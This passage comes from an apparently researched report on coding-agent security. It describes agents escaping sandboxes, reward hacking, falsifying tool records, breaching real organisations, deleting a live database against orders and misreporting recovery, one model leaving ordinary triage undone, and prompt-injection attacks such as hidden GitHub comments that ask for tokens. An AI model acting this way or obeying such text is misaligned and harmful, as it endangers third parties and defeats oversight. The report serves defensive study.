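| --- | --- | --- |
| GhostApproval | The attack fails | The user sees the real file and can refuse |
| Novee's findings in Claude Code and Codex | The attack fails | The agent may obey the text but can't get the secrets out or gain privileges |
| Comment and Control | The attack fails | The attack still works |
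| Plugin4Shell | The attack still works | The attack fails |
| AI Now demonstration | The attack fails | The attack still works |

Plugin4Shell is a failure of the harness alone, because the wrong code arrives before the model is involved. The AI Now attack is a failure of two models, because the agent's model chose to run the program and the reviewing model allowed it. GhostApproval and Novee's attacks on Claude Code and Codex required both the harness and the model to fail.

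Most of the harness failures are familiar from older software. Programmers have long had to check where a link leads, how another program will interpret an option and which processes can read a secret, but the same mistakes keep appearing in products from competing companies. The security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI code editors and assistants over six months, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-Powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster*. When so many products share a weakness, the cause is more likely to be a rushed or copied design than one programmer's mistake.

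The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A vendor can fix a faulty path check in a particular version and test the fix. Prompt injection has no such fix, as David C explained, but the harness can still limit the damage. In Comment and Control, for instance, the agent was supposed to post comments and could already read the secrets, so the vendor could change the design to keep the secrets out of the agent's reach.

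### Getting the fix to users

Other companies build Claude Code into their products, which can remain vulnerable after Anthropic releases a fix. When Anthropic published its advisory on the Hugging Face flaw, users with automatic updates already had the corrected version, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory. But Red Hat's OpenShift Dev Spaces, a cloud service for developers, included version 2.1.138, which has the flaw, and Red Hat listed the fix as deferred.

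In April, Guan reported a hole in Claude Code's network sandbox, and Anthropic closed the report because it had already found and patched the problem. In The Register's *Even Claude agrees*, Guan accepts that timeline but objects that Anthropic published neither a CVE number nor a changelog entry. Someone who relied on the sandbox in an older version would not have known it was unsafe and would have had no reason to update.

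## Measurements of agents in use on public platforms

A flaw in Claude Code or Codex can do more harm if many people use the agent and let it act without checking each step. Researchers estimate how common such use is from the traces agents leave in public code and from session records.

### Agent-written code on GitHub

An agent may be listed as the author or co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes), and projects that use agents often contain instruction files for them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) uses these traces to estimate that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents by mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), by the same group, estimates the share at 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects.

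Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same method to projects created since the end of August 2025. They found traces of agents in 72% of 12,794 new projects, compared with 26% of the older ones. The median share of commits that agents had helped with was about 30% in the new projects and 10% in the older ones. The new projects aren't typical of GitHub, though. Each had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within months of its creation, thresholds that are easier to reach with an agent, and an unusual number were tools for AI agents.

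The share of pull requests that agents write is less certain. On 1 December, Amplifying (2026), a small research group, found a public sign of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. Its tracker, *Agent Trends* (2026), had shown 32.5% on 27 September, and the group reported 21% on 31 October. Sampling may explain part of this difference. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) counted 29.4 million new public issues and pull requests in September, or about 680 a minute. At that rate, 1,990 pull requests arrive within minutes, so the result may depend on the time of day.

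The traces also depend on the harness's instructions to the model for signing its work. Paixão and colleagues studied the text that harnesses send to models and found that some releases changed the instructions on attribution. A count of agent-marked pull requests could therefore rise or fall even if people use agents as before. Such changes are hard to follow. Claude Code had 494 stable releases in about 18 months, and for the four open-source agents, the developers' records directly explained only 48% of the changes examined. Paixão and colleagues also cite a study of Qwen Code in which the tokens used per task rose by about 70% over 35 releases with the same model. A trend in how much agents do can thus come from the harness as well as from users or models.

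### Sessions, sub-agents and approvals

Anthropic has published figures about its own product, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Outsiders can't check these figures. An independent source, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

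| Measure | Anthropic, about its own product | SWE-chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time the agent works after one prompt | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Time exceeded after one prompt in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Prompts after which the user interrupts the agent | 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Prompts per session | About 4 in a typical session | About 13 on average |

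In these data, agents therefore work mostly in short bursts, and runs of many hours, like those in benchmarks and experiments, are rare. But Anthropic's second report covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that other use is a substantial share of activity. That other use probably includes agents that run unattended in continuous integration.

An agent can take many actions in a short burst. According to Anthropic, one prompt leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

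Many users also approve those commands in advance. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change from approving each action to watching for trouble. Watching helps when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong task, but it's a weak defence against theft because a command that sends out a key can finish before the user has read it.

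Anthropic says that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In SWE-chat, however, it asked after only about 3% of prompts, less often than users interrupted it.

In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent gave at least one task to a sub-agent, and in 28% it used a skill. More than 45% of all tool calls were shell commands, while 1.4% used tools from MCP servers and 0.3% used web tools. Hostile text would therefore have more chances to reach these agents through files and command output than through web pages. Other developers may work differently, because the volunteers are early adopters working on public code and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, which makes the logging tool.

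In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A security scanner flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 added lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The scanner's warnings aren't proven flaws, and the two groups of sessions may involve different kinds of projects, so the agent may not have caused the whole gap.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

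Usage data show how many agents a hostile text could reach, but not how many such texts exist. Nakibly and Babo searched for them on GitHub. Both work at Radware, a security company, and Nakibly is also at the Technion, an Israeli university. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026 and added older items and comments from a public archive, for a total of 142.7 million.

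Nakibly and Babo searched for text that agents see but people don't. The source of a GitHub issue can contain comments that the web page doesn't display. An agent usually receives the raw source, so it reads these comments too. Nakibly and Babo had first considered searching for typical phrases of prompt injection. In a month of data, that method left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English and people discussing or testing prompt injection.

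| Step | Items left |
| --- | --- |
| Collect issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, except routine marks left by software | 4,902,477 |
| Keep those that a fast model flags as addressed to an AI | 34,448 |
| Keep those that a stronger model confirms | 13,141 |
| Remove text copied from the projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| Keep those that people confirm | 2,281 |

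Many projects give contributors a template to fill in, with hidden guidance for people or agents. GitHub copies the template into every new item, so the guidance looks as if each contributor had written it. To find these copies, Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of the projects' templates since August 2025. They removed the matches, which made up 60% of what the stronger model had kept.

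People then checked each of the remaining 5,251 items and sorted the genuine ones by purpose. They counted a text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, regardless of who wrote it.

| Purpose | Items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | A note telling other agents that one has taken the task |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request that the AI reviewer write in Japanese |
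| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | An instruction to leave the section for humans alone |
| Attack | 43 | A fake system message asking for secrets |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of those proved to be attacks. Another 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, which sound just as forceful as an attacker's. A further 56 steered or restricted agents without attacking them. The other 830 weren't findings, and included notes to human readers and owners' tests of their own agents.

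The models did badly partly because they were given little more than the title and the hidden text, while the reviewers could also look at the visible text, the repository and the code that reads the comment. This context matters because "Skip the security check" may be an ordinary setting if the project's owner wrote it for the project's agent, but an attack if a stranger did. The reviewers also found 11 attacks among the items that the models had labelled as only steering an agent's writing. Relying on the models' labels would have produced a count about 24 times the actual number of attacks and still missed a quarter of the real ones.

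The reviewers' labels involve judgement too. A second reviewer labelled 243 of the items without seeing the first reviewer's labels, and the two settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how many there were. The reviewers excluded harmless texts that were clearly tests, but kept six attacks that sent data to services popular with security researchers, because real attackers can use those services too. Some of the 43 are therefore probably researchers' probes.

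### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets available to the agent, such as access tokens. Sixteen tried to hijack the agent for the attacker's benefit. In one of these, a player of a small online game asked for a new command that would also secretly award the player a million points. The other eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it should pass.

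The attackers preferred prominent projects. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a company that makes search software. Another 11 came from a single account, which posted them as issues in its own repositories on the same day and told any agent that came to fix them to promote the account's other projects first. Excluding those 11, the six companies received 19 of 32 attacks. More than half of all the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually a triage agent. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the project's automation files first.

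In July 2026, someone reported in the Gemini CLI repository that the program crashed when an API key contained special characters. The visible text looked like an ordinary bug report, but a hidden comment addressed the agent that looks for duplicate issues. It claimed that the agent was in a maintenance mode and told it to use its shell to copy an access token. It also told the agent to disguise the token so that GitHub's automatic secret masking wouldn't catch it, and to store it under a name resembling the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed that output would have published the token. The attack would fail if the agent had no shell or powerful token, and an agent that only labels duplicates needs neither.

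The average of one attack in 3.3 million items understates the danger to a project like Gemini CLI. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in sequence, and in Gemini CLI's repository three more attacks appeared among the 7,328 numbers after an attack in March. That is about one in 2,400, more than a thousand times the average. An agent that reads every new issue there would have encountered all three. Applying the average to the earlier example of an agent that obeys 20% of attacks would lower the chance of a successful attack over 1,000 sessions from 63% to about 0.3%.

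Attacks in README files were even rarer. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in four of the two million repositories with the most stars. These were two distinct attacks, each with a copy in a renamed repository. One was an instruction for any model to buy a certain digital token. The other was an instruction for coding agents to run a long download and training procedure without asking the user for confirmation. A check of 250,000 newly created repositories found no attacks. The difference makes sense because anyone with an account can open an issue, while normally only a project's maintainers can change its README, and they have little reason to attack their own users.

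### Hidden comments as a channel between agents

Projects used two thirds of the hidden texts, the largest group, to communicate with their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. The earliest claim wins. All the agents can read the hidden comments, which don't clutter the page for people. About a quarter of these texts contained direct instructions to an AI from the maintainers or the project's template, such as what a reviewing agent should include in its report.

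Nakibly and Babo counted a comment in this group only if they could establish that an AI, or software belonging to a project's agents, had read it. They dropped 502 comments for which they found no such reader. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of the rest.

Use of the channel grew from 1.9 comments per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects in that part of the data rose from 11 to 69. The community using it is still small. Five projects account for 56% of the comments, and the typical project has one star. The true volume is probably higher, because agents mostly coordinate in comments below an issue, and the archive covers only a small sample of those.

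The comments are plain text on a public page, so anyone who can comment can write the same words. An agent that doesn't check the author could mistake a stranger's comment for one from an agent it works with. If one of the shop's agents approves changes by leaving a hidden comment, and another merges any change that has this comment, a stranger could approve their own change by posting the same comment. Nakibly and Babo found 47 comments in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check.

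The researchers found no attack that copied a project's real format. The closest was a forged note to a triage agent at Microsoft, in a format the attacker had made up. They didn't check whether the projects' software verifies who wrote a comment, so it is unknown how many of these channels a stranger could use. A project can keep strangers out by accepting such comments only from its own accounts, or by using a label that only maintainers can set.

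### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by giving each one to five models. Each model received the issue, a short description of its job and four imitation tools, including a shell. It could ask to use the tools, but nothing ran. Each model responded once to the original text and once to the text without its hidden comments.

| Model | Obeyed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
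| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, which Nakibly and Babo describe as the smallest and fastest of the five models, 19% succeeded. These included four of the eight meant to forge a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. Seven of the eight successes were against a triage agent. Triage runs on every new issue, so projects have good reason to choose a cheap, fast model for it, and this vulnerable combination may be common.

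With 43 attacks, a measured rate of 19% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 33%, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The models could also respond only once, so the test doesn't measure how they would behave in an attack with several steps. The projects' real instructions may be stronger or weaker than those in the test. The measured rates are far below the highest rates in laboratory experiments, perhaps because these attackers hadn't refined their texts as the researchers had.

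Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every attack but gave no answer to half of the issues, which left the ordinary work on them undone. In six cases, it still gave no answer after the hidden text was gone.

No model obeyed an attack once the hidden comments were removed. The experiment's design made this almost certain, because the instructions were in the comments, and a response counted as obedience only if the model didn't do the same thing without them. The result still confirms that removing hidden comments stops this kind of attack, and GitHub already removes them for its Copilot cloud agent. But this also removes a project's own hidden notes, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing comments by strangers and keeping those by the project's members.

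### What the census misses

The census covers only hidden text, so it would miss instructions that an attacker writes openly in the title or body of an issue, or in a pull request title, as in Guan's attack. The census also leaves out commit messages, code and instruction files, where many of the laboratory attacks put their text. No outside count can include private repositories, where companies keep most of their valuable code. The 43 attacks are therefore a lower bound on prompt injection on GitHub.

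Coverage of public comments is thin too. The archive held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection recorded in August 2026, and that collection contained no comments. The models that screened the hidden text may also have filtered out some attacks before any person saw them.

Items deleted before the researchers could collect them are missing from the data, although attacks seem to be rarely deleted. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. The account that had posted the 11 promotional issues had removed seven of them, and only one attacked project had deleted an item. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but a closed issue keeps its text, so an agent that searches old reports for duplicates can still read it.

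The census also can't show whether any of the attacks worked. An issue page records what the attacker asked for, but evidence of a stolen token would be in the project's logs or on the attacker's server. An attack's sophistication isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded, because the outcome also depends on what the agent could access.

### Malicious and hijacked skills

Attackers can also reach agents through skills, and the counts for these are much larger. Li and colleagues, in a paper on skill security, report that a campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in a large community marketplace to steal credentials. Another campaign ran throughout July and reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. The July campaign collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-registry tokens from developers' machines and continuous-integration systems.

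These figures are second-hand, and most counts of malicious skills come from companies that sell protection against them. Installation counts also don't measure the number of victims. One developer may install a skill on several machines, a CI system may reinstall it on every run, and some copies may never have found a secret to steal.

Li and colleagues also cite a study published in January 2026 that scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them. A weakness may be an honest mistake, such as a skill asking for more access than it needs, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are malicious. Automatic labels can also be very inaccurate. In the GitHub census, people confirmed only 3% of the items that the models had labeled as attacks. That rate doesn't apply to other scanners, but a count of suspicious skills means little without a similar manual check.

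Even so, attackers in the two campaigns worked at a larger scale than the census found in issues. One likely reason is that a malicious skill can include its own program and keep the user's approval across sessions, while an attack in an issue has to get a particular agent to follow its instructions each time.

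## Reported incidents

An investigation by the victim can often show whether an attack worked, which the text of a GitHub issue can't. A post-mortem reconstructs an incident from logs, timestamps and altered files. It can prove that a harm happened outside a researcher's demonstration and show the order in which things went wrong. Post-mortems can't be used to work out how often such incidents happen, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing happened and companies can't report incidents they didn't notice. The company at fault also often writes the post-mortem.

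Reported incidents fall into three groups: attackers using developers' agents, agents doing damage by mistake, and agents going beyond their assignment with no attacker involved. The distinction matters for defence because filtering out hostile text can stop an attacker, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database on its own.

### An issue title and an altered package

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone published an altered version of its command-line program on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of the incident.

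In December 2025, Cline set up a CI agent based on Claude to triage new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. A title containing instructions could therefore get the agent to run a stranger's code.

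The agent's GitHub token let it read the repository and edit issues but not change code, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. But the triage workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that released new versions of Cline every night. An attacker who planted files in the cache could run code in the release workflow, which held the publishing credentials.

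Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February, then removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The page Cline used to check the result listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked, and an outsider used it eight days later.

| Step | Did it need an agent? |
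| --- | --- |
| A stranger's issue title makes Cline's CI system run commands | Yes, in this workflow |
| Planted files carry the attack into the release workflow | No |
| The release workflow exposes the publishing credentials | No |
| The exposed token survives the clean-up | No, this was a human error |
| The outsider publishes the package and developers install it | No |

Rizwan doesn't say explicitly how the outsider got the token. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, someone noticed Khan's public test of the flaw before he disclosed it and used the triage agent to steal the secrets. The dates fit this account. If someone stole the token through the triage agent, they must have done it before Cline removed the workflow, no more than half an hour after Khan's disclosure. Soon after the incident, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker's identity and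 aim were unknown.

The altered package differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed the personal assistant OpenClaw. The package was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The download count isn't the number of victims, but Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

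Rizwan calls the added script benign, and it contained no command to start OpenClaw. But the attacker could have used the token to deliver any program the same way, so the attacker's restraint limited the harm more than any defence did. Cline has since removed its triage agents and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular workflow run. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in CI while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

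### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025, an attacker planned to use an agent at the last step of an attack, whereas the Cline attack needed one only at the first. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code, and Amazon included the code in a release. The news site 404 Media published the code's instruction to the agent, which was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon concluded that a syntax error had kept the code from running, and released a corrected version of the extension.

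The attacker did not need an agent to get the code into the extension or to do the damage, since a malicious extension can delete files with ordinary code. But an agent can search the machine and list the cloud resources itself, which would have saved the attacker the work of finding out what each user had.

An attack in August 2025 on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, shows how the Cline attack could have begun without an agent. Nx had a workflow that passed the title of each pull request to a shell, which could run a command contained in the title. The attacker obtained a publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx, which stole secrets from developers' machines and tried to use any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agent on the machine to help find them.

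Nx and Cline therefore made much the same mistake in letting a title written by a stranger control a shell. Nx could fix this by having its workflow treat the title only as data, as parameterized queries do with user input to prevent SQL injection. Cline had no way to make a model do the same, so it removed the agent.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes the software and the company hosts it. Although nobody had attacked the agent and Lemkin had told it to make no further changes, it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

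The agent chose the command and when to run it, but the deletion was possible only because unfinished work and the live application used the same database. A careless developer or a faulty script with the same access could have done as much damage. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's history, and no permission enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

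There is less evidence for this incident than for Cline, and it consists mainly of Lemkin's public posts and Masad's reply. The posts include the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but a model generates such an explanation after the event from the text in its context, so it isn't a record of the cause.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presented the findings of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who had spent six days at OpenAI.

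The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a vulnerability in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach one shared service, which the agents used to install software packages.

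OpenAI reports that the trouble began on that package service two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

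By 4 July, the agents' heavy use had crashed the service. OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the flaws they knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

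| Date in July | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the package service and set up a new message board on it |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
| 11–13 | Agents take over parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to an ExploitGym run |
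| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and stops the tests |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

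The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed another private repository and opened a draft pull request, which started the repository's continuous integration, but nobody merged the change.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most were never on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. No person chose the target, although a person could have exploited the same exposed credentials and flaws.

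### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI and METR both conclude that the agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

METR's account depends on how the agents expected to be scored. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. From then on, any of them could produce a correct flag without attacking its target. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read each run's record and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face would have records of other runs that showed how to get past this check. OpenAI's version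 of the test had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their flags.

METR's explanation is the more convincing account of the main motive because it fits the order of events. Most of the agents on the board had tasks that they considered impossible, and by the time of the attack they already had a way to produce the flags. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But Greenblatt reports that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to their own task or obtaining credentials for the group. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of this material, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced an action.

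In the transcripts, METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined because it might help the others on the board. This contradicts an early suggestion, made by Fortune (2026) in July, that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

To study the scorer, agents set up automatic triggers that would send information to the board once an agent had submitted its answer. Agents with little budget left gave up their own chance of passing to set off the triggers. This required a group, because a lone agent's run would end before the information arrived.

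Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own tool calls, so that one command appeared in the transcript while another ran. METR found falsified output in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones. The technique could undermine any check for cheating that relies on such records, including the one Terminal-Bench's maintainers use.

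The impossible tasks clearly contributed to agents' use of the board. OpenAI's runs included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to find the board and take part.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it couldn't see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. OpenAI's model learned to cheat from faulty tasks that rewarded cheating by accident, whereas Hu and colleagues had to deliberately train their models to cheat.

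The conditions were far from those of a developer using Codex. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never meant to release. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Both models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, the instructions that OpenAI gives its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding Codex's harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level. Outsiders haven't confirmed that figure, and METR's assignment didn't include checking OpenAI's safeguards.

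### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they break into a simulated network to find hidden data. The prompt said that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

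The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on Python's public registry | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
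| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Recognised that the system was real and stopped |

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from that computer, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. The theft did not require the company to use an agent, because its scanner ran the code as it would any new package.

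Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably describes how they began, since the models had good grounds to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system but didn't stop. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases with different tasks.

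The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring, though they had their normal safety training. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case from Irregular's tests of OpenAI models. Those models also had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents, which might have remained unknown without OpenAI's disclosure and the search that followed. The number of reported incidents therefore depends on how hard companies look. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

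### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

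In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

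The attack targeted the same weak points as the attacks on Cline and Nx, but this time the attacker was an agent. Ordinary code review stopped it. AISI's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and only because the agent had used an anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits. But as OpenAI points out, the agents received no explicit rules on how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had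 everything they needed to solve the task.

According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate and accounts that others could use, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so the agents made far fewer than 19 separate decisions to overstep.

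Rates from such tests don't carry over to other settings. Agents acted outside their assignment in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found breaches in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed. Much of this almost 2,000-fold gap must come from differences in the conditions. AISI gave every agent an open connection and counted any unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model might have reached the internet and counted only successful break-ins.

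AISI has since tested for such behaviour in simulations and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds, citing OpenAI's documentation of outside tests, that Astra sometimes asked for permission and continued without receiving it.

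### Attack tests and ordinary coding

In a simulation of everyday work based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, however, OpenAI found that Astra's actions drew about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists prompt injection better and is less likely to take destructive actions in workplace settings.

Both results can be true because the tasks are so different. In an attack test, the agent is told to break into a system and must judge which targets are permitted. Repairing the shop's product page involves no break-in, so an agent would have to depart much further from its task to attack a stranger's project. A more skilled and persistent agent may do more harm when its task is an attack and still cause fewer problems in a codebase.

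Neither result establishes how Astra behaves when a developer uses it. AISI's result comes from simulations, and OpenAI ran the Codex comparison on its own model and its own staff's tasks. Even half as many warnings could be a large number. OpenAI notes that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which could make simulation results look better than its behavior in real use.

Ordinary coding shares some of the conditions that preceded these incidents. Developers give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as passing a test that is itself wrong, and agents often run into missing files and broken connections. The OpenAI agents that first misused the package service, in May, weren't taking an attack test. One was completing a spreadsheet and couldn't open the files that the task linked to, so it tried to break through the service to get them. The agent that left the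 first note, four days later, was looking for a protein database file.

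## Tests of defences

The simplest defence against hostile text is to remove it before the model reads it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the GitHub attacks with the hidden comments removed, no model followed the attackers' instructions. Software can find hidden comments without interpreting them, but removing them doesn't stop instructions in visible text, error messages or test files.

### Detecting injections in what the agent reads

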